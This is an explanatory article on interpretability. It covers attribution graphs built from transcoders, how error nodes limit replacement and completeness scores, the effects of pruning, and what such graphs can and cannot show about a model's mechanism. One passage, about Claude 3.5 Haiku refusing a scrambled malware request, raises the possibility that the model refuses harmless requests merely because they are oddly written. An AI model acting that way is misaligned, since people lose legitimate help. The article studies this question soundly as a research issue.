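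How much that figure shows depends on whether the replacement model they measured contained error terms. They used 50 prompts for each of the three operations, so 98.7% means two mismatches in 150. Without error terms, the agreement is evidence that the transcoders capture most of what the small model needs on these prompts. With error terms, the agreement was forced, and rounding in 16-bit arithmetic could account for the two mismatches. In that case, the transcoders might have missed the extraction of facts entirely while the error terms supplied it. Suppressing features would then have had no effect on extraction, as the researchers observed, even though the original model had a mechanism for it. A forced match is therefore especially misleading when a study reports a negative result.

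Their positive finding doesn't depend on the exact match. On prompts held out from the search, they compared the effect of zeroing each circuit's ten most recurrent features with that of zeroing random active features in the same layers. The two effects on the probability of the model's answer differed by 0.259 for the decision about entries. They differed by 0.004 for extraction and 0.012 for question answering, too little to distinguish from zero.

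### Does exactness at least rule out bad explanations?

The exact match can't filter out wrong explanations. An explanation that failed to reproduce the output would be wrong, but the match holds for every set of features, so it rules none of them out. It can't rule out wrong labels either, because labels never enter the arithmetic. If someone swapped the labels "say D_" and "say _A" in the acronym graph, the explanation would become false and the logits would stay the same. The match can only exclude mistakes in the calculation.

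The exact match also doesn't make the local replacement model a better explanation than the uncorrected one. Both use the same features, weights and labels, and the local version only adds constants copied from the original model. If the features explain an answer poorly, adding these constants doesn't make them explain it any better.

Agreement with the full model would be weak evidence about mechanism even if error terms didn't guarantee it. Some researchers look for circuits by deleting connections from a model until only a small part remains, and these pruned circuits can and do disagree with the full model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, two different pruned circuits can both preserve all of the full model's predictions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests a circuit found by an automatic search for the task of naming the person who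 receives something. The circuit agreed with the full model on 98.7% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 9.3% of those that it gets wrong. Many mechanisms lead to the right answer, so agreement on right answers does little to distinguish them. The same paper tries adding a correction to a circuit's output and warns that this "does not establish the original circuit's causal fidelity". The warning is about pruned circuits, but it applies more strongly to error terms, which correct every layer.

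Features that make sense to a human reader and successful edits to features can both support a graph, but an exact match adds no evidence to either. The evidence that a random transcoder would look like nonsense is weaker than one might expect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Anton Korznikov and colleagues on sparse autoencoders in which part of the dictionary, such as the decoder, stayed frozen at its random starting values while the rest was trained. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The results are for autoencoders, and the trained parts still adapted to the model, so they don't show that an entirely random transcoder would look sensible. In a stricter experiment, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues tested whether edits to a few features could control a model's answer,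 and dictionaries with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

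## How much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes?

Error nodes' share of a graph's influence depends on the transcoder and the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs that explain the same logits for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer research model completes with "telephone". Error nodes account for 39% of the influence on the output in the graph built from a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, and 63% in the graph built from 10 million per-layer transcoder features.

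### From edge weights to influence

Edge weights in an attribution graph can be positive or negative, and their scale differs from one target node to the next. Adding up the edges that leave error nodes would therefore mean little. Ameisen and colleagues first put all targets on the same scale. They take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for its target:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

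The results form a matrix $A$ (unrelated to the attention pattern), with targets as rows and sources as columns. Each row with any entries sums to one, so each entry is the share of a target's input that comes directly from one source.

The example feature from the first section received 2.0 from an earlier feature, 0.7 from a token, −0.6 from an inhibiting feature and 0.9 from an error node. The absolute weights add up to 4.2, so the error node's share is 0.21. Dividing by the pre-activation of 3.0 instead would give 0.30. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative weights to zero, which gives a share of 0.25. With absolute values, an input that inhibits a feature counts as much as one that excites it equally strongly.

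Bias terms get no share of the influence. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen use have encoder and decoder biases, but the only sources in their graphs are tokens, features and error nodes. If the feature above had an encoder bias of −0.5, its pre-activation would drop to 2.5, but the four shares would not change. The decoder bias is a constant vector that the transcoder adds to its output on every input. It is part of the reconstruction, not the error term, so the scores don't include it.

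The matrix $A$ covers direct edges only, but an error node can also act on the output through a chain of features. Ameisen and colleagues define the strength of a path as the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another as the summed strength of all paths between them. The entries of $A^2$ add up the paths with two edges, those of $A^3$ the paths with three, and so on:

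$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can be longer than the graph's depth. The closed form avoids computing each power separately.

Most graphs have several logit nodes. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. A node's influence on the output is the average of its influence on these logits, weighted by their probabilities $p_y$:

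$$v_s = \sum_{y} p_y\, B_{y,s}$$

Ameisen and colleagues checked on 20 prompts whether this number predicts effects in the original model. They switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

The two scores follow from $v$. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at tokens:

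$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} v_s}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} v_s + \sum_{\text{errors}} v_s}$$

The error share is $1 - R$. For the completeness score, let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of node $t$'s direct input that comes from error nodes. The score is the average of $1 - \varepsilon_t$ over the nodes, weighted by influence, where a logit node's own weight is its probability:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t v_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t v_t}$$

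Ameisen and colleagues say the completeness score gives "partial credit". A feature that gets most of its input from other features raises completeness even if error nodes dominate the graph further back. The replacement score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt.

### A graph with five nodes

Suppose a logit takes 0.6 of its input from a feature F and 0.4 from an error node. F takes 0.7 from a token and 0.3 from a second error node. The influence of each node on the logit is then:

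| Node | Paths to the logit | Influence | Share of own input from non-error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (the target itself) | 1 | 0.6 |
| F | direct | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Token | through F | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | no inputs |
| Error node into the logit | direct | 0.4 | no inputs |
| Error node into F | through F | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | no inputs |

The token has an influence of 0.42, which is the replacement score. The two error nodes have the remaining 0.58, which is the error share, even though each of the two nodes with inputs gets most of its input from non-error nodes.

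Completeness depends on which nodes enter the average. With the logit and F alone, it is

$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.6} = 0.64$$

The token and the error nodes have no inputs, so it's natural to leave them out of the average. But a program that computes each node's non-error share as one minus its error share will give them a share of one, because they receive nothing from error nodes. Including them raises completeness to 2.02/2.60, or 0.78, even though the graph hasn't changed. The score rises partly because error nodes count as fully explained. Completeness scores are only comparable if they are averaged the same way.

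The replacement score distinguishes the three transcoders of the earlier toy model, which all gave a "yes" logit of 8. The transcoder that copies the model's neurons leaves no errors and scores 1.00, while the arbitrary one scores 0.29. The one that always outputs zero has no active features but still scores 0.25, because the embedding contributes 2 of the 8 without passing through any MLP.

### Why longer paths lower the replacement score

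Both scores can be understood through a random walk that starts at a logit. At each step, the walk moves back to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to its share. It ends when it reaches a token or an error node, since neither has inputs. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token. Completeness, averaged over nodes with inputs, is the fraction of all steps that don't land on an error node.

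Suppose every node takes a fifth of its input from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80 however deep the graph is. But a walk has a 0.20 chance of landing on an error node at each step, so its chance of reaching a token is 0.80 if the path takes one step, 0.64 for two, 0.51 for three and 0.41 for four. A graph with longer paths can therefore have a much lower replacement score with almost the same completeness.

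The two scores together also determine how long the walks are. A walk lands on an error node at most once, because it ends there, and it does so with probability $1 - R$. If walks have $L$ steps on average, the fraction of steps that land on error nodes is $(1 - R)/L$. This fraction is also $1 - C$, so

$$L = \frac{1 - R}{1 - C}$$

In the five-node graph this gives 0.58/0.3625, or 1.6 steps. The last column below shows the results for the two graphs for the "telephone" prompt.

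| Transcoder (10 million features) | Replacement score | Completeness score | Implied steps per walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.95 |
| Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | 2.86 |

The risk of landing on an error node at each step is nearly the same in both graphs, 0.20 and 0.22. Walks in the per-layer graph take almost one more step, which accounts for most of the gap between 0.61 and 0.37.

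The same arithmetic suggests that Ameisen and colleagues used the narrower average for completeness, the one that gives 0.64 in the small example. If they had counted tokens and error nodes as fully explained, the cross-layer graph's scores would imply walks averaging 0.95 steps, and no walk can have fewer than one. Allowing for rounding could raise the figure to just above one, but then nearly every edge into the logit would have to come straight from a token or an error node.

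Ameisen and colleagues measured path lengths directly on another prompt, the capital-city analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The average path from token to logit had 2.3 edges in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. The difference comes largely from amplification. The per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each of which activates the next, while the cross-layer graph has Copenhagen features only at layer 1. If each step had a 0.2 risk of ending at an error node, a walk would get through seven steps about one time in five. A long chain also breaks if the dictionary lacks a feature for one of its links.

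A cross-layer transcoder therefore raises the replacement score partly by shortening the graph, whether or not the original model computes its answer in as few steps. Ameisen and colleagues note that the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt contains a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this chain, so if the original model has it too, the graph with the better score is missing part of the mechanism.

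### Reconstruction error and dictionary size

Papers that train transcoders usually report reconstruction error, which measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's, relative to the size of the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues report an average normalized error across layers of about 11.5% for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 18-layer model's CLT averages 88 active features per token, and Haiku's averages 235.

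These percentages are much smaller than the 39% of influence that came from error nodes on the "telephone" prompt, but the two measures don't conflict. If the percentages are mean squared errors, as the training loss is, then a typical error vector is about a third as long as the output it corrects in the 18-layer model ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$), and nearly half as long in Haiku. Errors also enter at every layer, and the replacement score counts all of them. However, an error affects the graph only if a later node responds to it. An error vector at right angles to every direction that later features and logits respond to would worsen the reconstruction and leave the scores unchanged.

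Larger dictionaries do better on all of these measures. On the 18-layer model, reconstruction error fell as the CLT grew, while the number of active features stayed roughly the same. On Haiku, both fell. The replacement and completeness scores, averaged over 260 prompts from ordinary web and book-free text, also rose with dictionary size, but each increase in size improved them less than the one before. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer features brought the largest improvement.

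Experiments on open-weight models show that lower reconstruction error doesn't always mean a lower error share. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. Within a given kind, lower reconstruction error was closely associated with a higher replacement score, but the relationship shifted from one kind to another.

Skip transcoders show most clearly that lower reconstruction error doesn't always bring a better replacement score. A skip transcoder is a per-layer transcoder with an additional linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output. The map isn't sparse and training doesn't penalize it, so it easily improves reconstruction. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones with the same number of active features, but their replacement scores were generally no better. Lindsey and colleagues suspect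 that the linear map passes on errors from earlier layers, because it acts on everything in the residual stream. All of the map's output counts toward reconstruction, but only the part that comes from earlier features improves the replacement score. On Llama, the gain in reconstruction was large enough that skip transcoders had better replacement scores.

They also fine-tuned a skip transcoder for GPT-2 to make the uncorrected replacement model's predictions more like the original's. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the unexplained part of the MLP outputs hardly changed (0.226 before, 0.23 after). But the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. So a transcoder can become a better substitute for the MLPs while error nodes take a slightly larger part in its graphs.

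### What pruning does to the scores

Scores computed on the full graph are too favourable to the pruned graph that researchers read. The pruning algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues keeps the most influential nodes until together they account for 80% of the total influence, then does the same for the remaining edges with a threshold of 98%. Hanna and Ameisen use the same thresholds. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to keep graphs readable without losing important paths.

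To see how much of the explanation pruning removes, they recompute the scores with every dropped node counted as an error. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", different node thresholds give these results:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
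| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the completeness score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04 and leaves 99 more nodes to interpret. On this prompt, the default setting leaves nearly a third of the weighted input to the remaining nodes unexplained, and some of that input comes from features that the transcoder did find.

When pruning removes a node, Lindsey and colleagues add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a target receives 4 from a token, 3 from a feature and −2 from an error node at the feature's layer and position. The error node's share is 2/9, or 0.22. If pruning removes the feature, the error node's contribution becomes 3 − 2 = 1, and its share falls to 1/5, or 0.20. The graph now seems to explain slightly more of the target's input,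 even though it contains less. Counting the feature as a separate error would have given an error share of 5/9, or 0.56.

Researchers can get a small graph by pruning or by training a transcoder with fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two methods for CLTs on GPT-2 by pruning graphs from more and less sparse transcoders to the same size. Replacement scores were best when the transcoder had roughly five to ten times as many active features as wanted in the final graph, and pruning removed the others. A replacement score is therefore hard to judge without the number of active features, since denser transcoders tend to score higher but leave more to interpret.

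Some nodes are missing before pruning begins. Hanna and Ameisen trace inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, because a full graph would not fit comfortably in memory. On long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues similarly work backwards from the output through the most influential nodes. Until they reach a node, their estimate of influence counts it as an error.

The diagrams with a few labelled supernodes that appear in papers are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues don't score them because the diagrams often omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition, and a low score would partly reflect that choice. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* does score selected subgraphs. Its pipeline groups features by how they respond to related prompts. On two circuits for questions about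 capital cities, the resulting subgraphs had average scores of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. The replacement score means that a little under half of the influence in these subgraphs came from outside the explanation.

### How the scores vary between models and prompts

Scores from different models are hard to compare. The 0.723 for GPT-2 is higher than the 0.61 for the 18-layer model on the "telephone" prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues used a smaller model, a different kind of transcoder and different prompts. They also put an extra token at the start of each prompt and excluded it from the attribution, because GPT-2's vector at the first token position is unusually large and could distort the scores.

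Comparisons within one model are safer. On both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, but Lindsey and colleagues say the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. The GPT-2 comparison used about the same number of parameters for each, with widths of 32,768 for the CLTs and 131,072 for the per-layer transcoders. The size of the gap matters because Hanna and colleagues provide per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but CLTs for only two small models, Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

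Some groups judge their transcoders by other measures. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small to study how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a larger number. The CLT had 79 active features per token and a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire calls consistent with the results of Ameisen and colleagues. Token accuracy doesn't measure the error share in the graph for this prompt. The fine-tuning experiment showed that the uncorrected model's predictions can even improve while the replacement score falls.

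An average also hides large differences between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to flag prompts on which their method does badly. Their most extreme published example is a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling and capital letters, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. On the scrambled words, almost all the nodes in the graph are error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues find unsurprising because the prompt is far from the transcoder's training data. Ordinary prompts can have this problem too. Lindsey and colleagues, who worked mostly with small open models and ordinary sentences, report that in many cases error nodes were too prevalent for them to trace the important circuits.

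## What can a graph not claim when error nodes carry much of the influence?

A researcher can't trace influence back past an error node, because error nodes have no inputs. The edge from an error node to a feature gives the size and sign of the effect on that feature of whatever the transcoder missed, but not which prompt words or earlier features led to that effect. The error share therefore limits how much a graph can explain. In the cross-layer graph for the "telephone" prompt, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. The paths from the prompt to the answer account for the other 61%, and studying the graph more closely can't raise that share.

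Every node in a graph has its own ceiling. Write $R_t$ for the share of the influence on node $t$ that starts at the prompt's tokens. Tokens have $R = 1$ and error nodes have $R = 0$. Any other node takes the weighted average of its inputs, where $A_{t,s}$ is again the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$:

$$R_t = \sum_s A_{t,s}\,R_s$$

In the earlier five-node graph, feature F has $R = 0.7$, so the logit has $R = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42$. If F took all its input from error nodes, the logit would still get 60% of its direct input from a known feature, but none of the influence on it would trace back to the prompt. A graph can therefore show the last steps before the answer but almost nothing about the earlier ones.

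The ceiling is also generous, because it counts all influence through features as explained, even if no one understands those features. In Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a group of features they associate with Jordan and other celebrities includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. They list the gap between a feature's label and what the feature represents as another major source of error, and no score measures it.

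### Why the sign of the errors matters

The error share uses absolute values, so it can't show whether the errors supported the answer or opposed it. Suppose a model prefers token X to token Y. The margin is the logit of X minus the logit of Y, and each node contributes its edge into X minus its edge into Y. Bias terms aside, these contributions add up to the margin. The two graphs below have the same margin and the same error share, counting only direct contributions.

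| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| Features that favour X | +5 | +2 |
| Features that favour Y | 0 | −3 |
| Error nodes | −3 | +3 |
| Margin | +2 | +2 |
| Error share | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Margin from features alone | +5 | −1 |

In graph A, the error nodes work against the model's answer, X, so the features alone favour X more strongly than the model does. In graph B, the features alone favour Y, so the model's answer of X depends on the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Someone could still build a plausible explanation of graph B from the features that contribute +2, but those contributions, though real, aren't why the model chose X.

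The edges in a graph have signs, which disappear only when someone computes the scores, so a researcher can add up the signed contributions of all error nodes without running the model again. If a paper reports just the absolute values, readers can conclude that the features favour the answer on their own only if the error nodes' absolute contributions sum to less than the margin, because the errors can't add more to the margin than that sum. In both graphs above the sum is 3 and the margin is 2, so the absolute values leave the question open.

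### "These features suffice for the answer"

A set of features suffices for an answer if the model would still give that answer without the error terms. For direct contributions, this means the features' own margin must be positive. The features can therefore suffice even when the error share is large, as long as the errors' net contribution to the answer is smaller than the total margin. Errors that oppose the answer on net always meet this condition. Graph A passes this test and graph B fails it.

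Passing this test isn't enough, because the margin compares only two tokens. Without the errors, a third token might overtake both, so a researcher has to repeat the test for every plausible rival. Graphs from Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library contain at most ten logit nodes, and the test can't be run on a token outside those ten because it has no edges to add up.

The test also leaves out the errors' indirect effects. The example feature from the first section had a pre-activation of 3.0, of which 0.9 came from an error node. Without the error, its pre-activation would be 2.1, still above its threshold of 1, but its downstream contributions would shrink by 30%. If its threshold were 2.5, the feature would switch off and contribute nothing, even though the errors' direct contribution to the margin might be zero.

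The strict test of whether the features suffice is to run the replacement model without error corrections. Even with the largest CLT, it agrees with the 18-layer model on only about half of the test prompts. Some of the failures occur because attention patterns also drift, so the features may suffice more often than that, but we can't assume that they suffice on a given prompt.

In their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, Samuel Marks and colleagues used autoencoders for the residual stream and for MLP and attention outputs, and compared circuits with and without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes damaged the circuits' performance much more than removing those for MLP and attention outputs. The error terms of a local replacement model are for MLP outputs, so the smaller drop in performance is the closer comparison. An error in the residual stream can contain anything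 that earlier layers wrote, while an error in an MLP output contains only what one layer added.

### "This path is the main one"

In a graph with one logit node, the strengths of all paths that start at tokens add up to the replacement score, and the strengths of all paths that start at error nodes add up to the error share, $\varepsilon$. Suppose the strongest path from the prompt has strength $p$ and the next strongest has $q$. The influence from error nodes might belong to the strongest path, in which case that path matters even more than the graph suggests. It might also all belong to the rival. The first path is therefore certain to be the main one only if

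$$p > q + \varepsilon$$

Since $p$ can't exceed $1 - \varepsilon$, no path can pass when the error share is one half or more. This rules out every path in the per-layer graph for the "telephone" prompt, where the error share is 0.63. In the cross-layer graph, a path would need a lead of 0.39 over its nearest rival, and all the paths together have only 0.61. Three equally strong paths, one for each letter of an acronym, would have about 0.20 each, so none would pass.

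In the worst case, all the error nodes feed one hidden rival mechanism, which is unlikely because they sit at many layers and positions. Their positions also narrow down where their influence comes from. In a language model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so an error node on the third token of a prompt depends only on the first three tokens. If most of the error influence is on the early words of a prompt, that influence can't come from a hidden path that starts at the later words. The graph then helps locate the missing step, but it doesn't explain what happens there.

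Path strengths also use absolute values, so the strongest path may oppose the answer. In graph B, the feature contribution with the largest magnitude is −3, which favours Y.

The share of influence credited to a group of features also depends on whether the total includes error nodes. Hanna and Ameisen measured how much of the flow between a circuit's inputs and its logits passes through planning features, such as the "accountant" features that lead Qwen-3 models to write "an". They report that the proportion is not large, and suggest that much of the flow goes through features that raise "a" and "an" alike. If those inputs are the prompt's tokens, the total excludes influence from error nodes. A group of features that carried 20% of the flow from tokens would carry about 12% of all influence in a graph with a replacement score of 0.61, and about 7% in a graph with a score of 0.37.

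The weaker claim that a feature contributes to the answer can hold however much influence the error nodes carry. Hanna and Ameisen tested this claim by changing the activations of a model's planning features. On examples the model got right, they set these features to zero, which made it worse at choosing the article, but only where the correct article was "an". On examples it got wrong, they multiplied the features' activations by five, which greatly improved performance on the "an" examples. Multiplying randomly chosen features gave no improvement. These results would stand even if error nodes carried most of the influence, because they show only whether the planning features have an effect.

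### "Nothing else is involved"

To claim that it shows every feature that acted on a target, a graph would need an error share of zero, and even that wouldn't be enough. The edge from an error node to a feature is one number, the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the whole error vector as it arrives at the feature. If the transcoder missed two features and one contributes +2 while the other contributes −2, the edge is zero, although both missing features acted on the target. On another prompt, where only one of the two is active, the target's value would change, and the first graph would give no basis for predicting that change.

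Attribution graphs also leave out features that the transcoder learned but that were inactive on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the inactivity of the "can't answer" features is part of the explanation, but a graph of active features doesn't contain them. The researchers identified such features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known entity and one about an unknown one, such as the invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. These omissions don't raise the error share, because an inactive feature contributes zero to everything after it. Leaving out influences that act by changing attention patterns doesn't raise it either.

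### Are the errors noise or unread computation?

These limits would matter less if the errors were noise. Noise here means error with no content relevant to the task, since the MLP and the transcoder are fixed functions and the error on a given prompt is the same every time. We can't tell from the error share whether the errors are noise in this sense, because a random vector also has a nonzero dot product with most encoder vectors, so random errors would produce edges and influence too.

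Much of the direct evidence comes from 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee found that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same size did, which suggested that autoencoders make systematic errors. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that two follow-up studies found that this gap disappears when the baseline perturbations instead point along the difference between two real activations.

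The two baselines probably differ because a completely random direction mostly misses the directions that later layers are sensitive to, whereas the difference between two activations reflects variation the model uses. If so, errors harm the model about as much as equally large changes in real content would. This result is weaker than Gurnee's original one, but it doesn't suggest that errors are harmless.

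Engels and colleagues then tested how much of the error they could predict from the activation. Using existing autoencoders for three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), they fitted a linear map from the activation to the error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They could predict the squared length of the error even better, typically explaining 70% to 95% of its variance, though less in the first and last few layers. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, these figures would have been near zero. The map also did more than correct the tendency of autoencoders to produce vectors that are slightly too short. If it had done only that, its predictions would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity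 was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues called the predictable part of the error linear and the rest nonlinear. An autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left about 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error is harder to describe but, for its size, about as important to the output.

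Larger dictionaries may not remove the error either. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the nonlinear error changed little as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features stayed fixed. A stronger method for choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If transcoders behave similarly, a larger dictionary would lower the error share only up to a point, and prompts with bad graphs would tend to still have bad graphs. Ameisen and colleagues did find that each increase in dictionary size improved the replacement score by less than the one before.

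When a larger dictionary raises the score by turning some of the influence from error nodes into influence from features, part of the transcoder error must have been features that the smaller dictionary lacked. Ameisen and colleagues give missing features as one reason for the "dark matter" in their graphs.

Their steering experiments suggest the same thing. To change the model's output by suppressing a feature, they often had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero did too little. They suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. One possible reason is that the error terms carry some of the same information as the features, and this information remains when the features are set to zero. Another is that a cross-layer feature writes to many layers and the experiments change only some of them.

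Results for autoencoders don't automatically transfer to transcoders. An autoencoder reconstructs the vector it receives, so an error that is linear in that vector means it reproduces some directions badly. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and a linear map from that input to the error is the same as the skip connection in Lindsey and colleagues' skip transcoders. On GPT-2, that connection improved reconstruction but generally not the replacement score. Predicting an error is therefore different from tracing it to the prompt.

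Engels and colleagues took a step towards tracing errors. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they predicted the error from the autoencoder outputs of the components that feed into that layer, and explained up to about 10% of it. They suggest that this could help circuit analysis immediately. In an attribution graph, it would give error nodes some inputs, but roughly nine tenths of the error would still have no traced source.

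Errors also respond to changes in the features before them, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found for autoencoder graphs. The researchers intervened on a model, then tried to reproduce the effect by giving the later features their exact new values. When they held the errors at their old values, the reproduction was off by 0.269 on average. When they used the new errors, it was exact up to rounding. So part of the intervention's effect passed through the errors, which would be odd if they were noise.

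The errors could also be partly computed features. A model may build up one feature over several layers, and each layer's part might not be recognizable until the last layer adds its own. The error nodes in those layers would then belong to one mechanism, and the finished feature would get most of its input from unlabeled nodes.

### A graph made mostly of error nodes

When Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a scrambled request for malware, features related to refusal are active on the tokens that mark the start of its reply. The graph supports a claim about this last step, that these features promote a refusal. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

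The graph fits at least two explanations for the refusal. The model may have worked out what the scrambled words meant and recognized the request as harmful, or it may have treated the scrambling itself as suspicious. The first would mean that the model reads disguised text well, and the second that it might refuse harmless requests if they are oddly written. Scrambling a harmless request in the same way and checking whether the model refuses it would help to tell the two apart without a graph.

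In this case the error share shows that the transcoder failed on this input, so nobody would mistake the graph for an explanation of the refusal. A graph is more likely to mislead when errors dominate only one part of it. Suppose that a graph has an overall replacement score of 0.6, but the feature central to the researcher's explanation has $R_t = 0.1$ because its inputs are mostly error nodes. The overall score would look acceptable, but the graph would leave most of that feature's input unexplained. Computing $R_t$ for the features in a published explanation would reveal this problem, and it requires only the edges that the researcher already has.

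### How papers present error nodes

Recent papers treat error nodes very differently, although most build their graphs in nearly the same way. Ameisen and colleagues keep error nodes in their interactive graphs and report the scores, but their simplified diagrams contain only selected features. They acknowledge that these diagrams only partly describe the model's computation.

*DifFRACT* keeps every error node when it prunes a graph to the features that carry 80% of the influence, so readers of the pruned graph can still see the errors. It also separates two kinds of missing influence. A transcoder error is what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. A truncation error stands for features that the transcoder found, but whose inputs the program did not compute because it had used up its budget of 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes per graph. More computing time reduces truncation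 errors, while only a better transcoder reduces transcoder errors. Ameisen and colleagues mix the two when they count unexplored nodes as errors on long prompts.

To keep graphs small, *DifFRACT* merges error nodes by summing all the transcoder errors in each layer and stream (the model processes image and text in separate streams). The total stays exact, but as the researchers acknowledge, contributions from different positions can cancel. Suppose a target receives 6 from features, +2 from an error at one position and −2 from an error at another. The errors make up 4/10 of the absolute contributions when counted separately, but none after merging. Error shares from before and after merging are therefore not comparable, and the share after merging is usually lower, which makes the graph look better. The figure that explains how the graphs are built omits error nodes.

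Hanna and Ameisen's main circuit figure shows how Qwen-3 14B comes to write "an" before "accountant". Its caption describes groups of labelled features and the edges between them, but doesn't mention error nodes. From the figure alone, a reader can't tell whether these groups carry most of the influence on "an" or only a little of it. Hanna and Ameisen give part of the answer elsewhere in the paper, where they measure the flow through planning features. Yang and colleagues leave error nodes out of their definition of the graph entirely, even though they compute the errors.

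*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier that uses attribution graphs to look for mistakes in a model's written reasoning. Its inputs include the total and mean influence of error nodes, the number of active features, statistics on how strongly those features are active, and the length of the shortest path from a token to a logit. If error nodes have more influence when the model reasons badly, that influence is a useful signal even though nobody can interpret what the nodes contain.

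This avoids the ceiling on explanation, but it does not show what causes the signal. Transcoders do worse on text unlike their training data, so high error influence may reflect unusual wording more than faulty reasoning. Path length is ambiguous in the same way, because if the transcoder lacks one feature on a short path, the shortest remaining path will be longer and the graph will look more fragmented, even though the model's computation is the same.

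## Does a small error contribution show that the features are the mechanism?

A small error contribution does not show that the features are the mechanism. A claim about mechanism states what the answer depends on, and therefore how the answer would change if the input did. A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output exactly on a prompt and still get those dependencies wrong.

### Why the change in the error matters more than its size

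At a single MLP layer, the transcoder's reconstruction and its error both vary with the layer's input $x$:

$$y(x) = \hat{y}(x) + e(x)$$

If a researcher changes the input to $x'$, for instance by suppressing an earlier feature, the features recompute their activations but the error term stays at $e(x)$. The layer's output in the local replacement model is then $\hat{y}(x') + e(x)$, while the original layer's output is $\hat{y}(x') + e(x')$. The prediction is wrong by

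$$e(x') - e(x)$$

An error of 10 both at the prompt and after the change does not make the prediction wrong, but an error that grows from 0 to 3 makes it wrong by 3.

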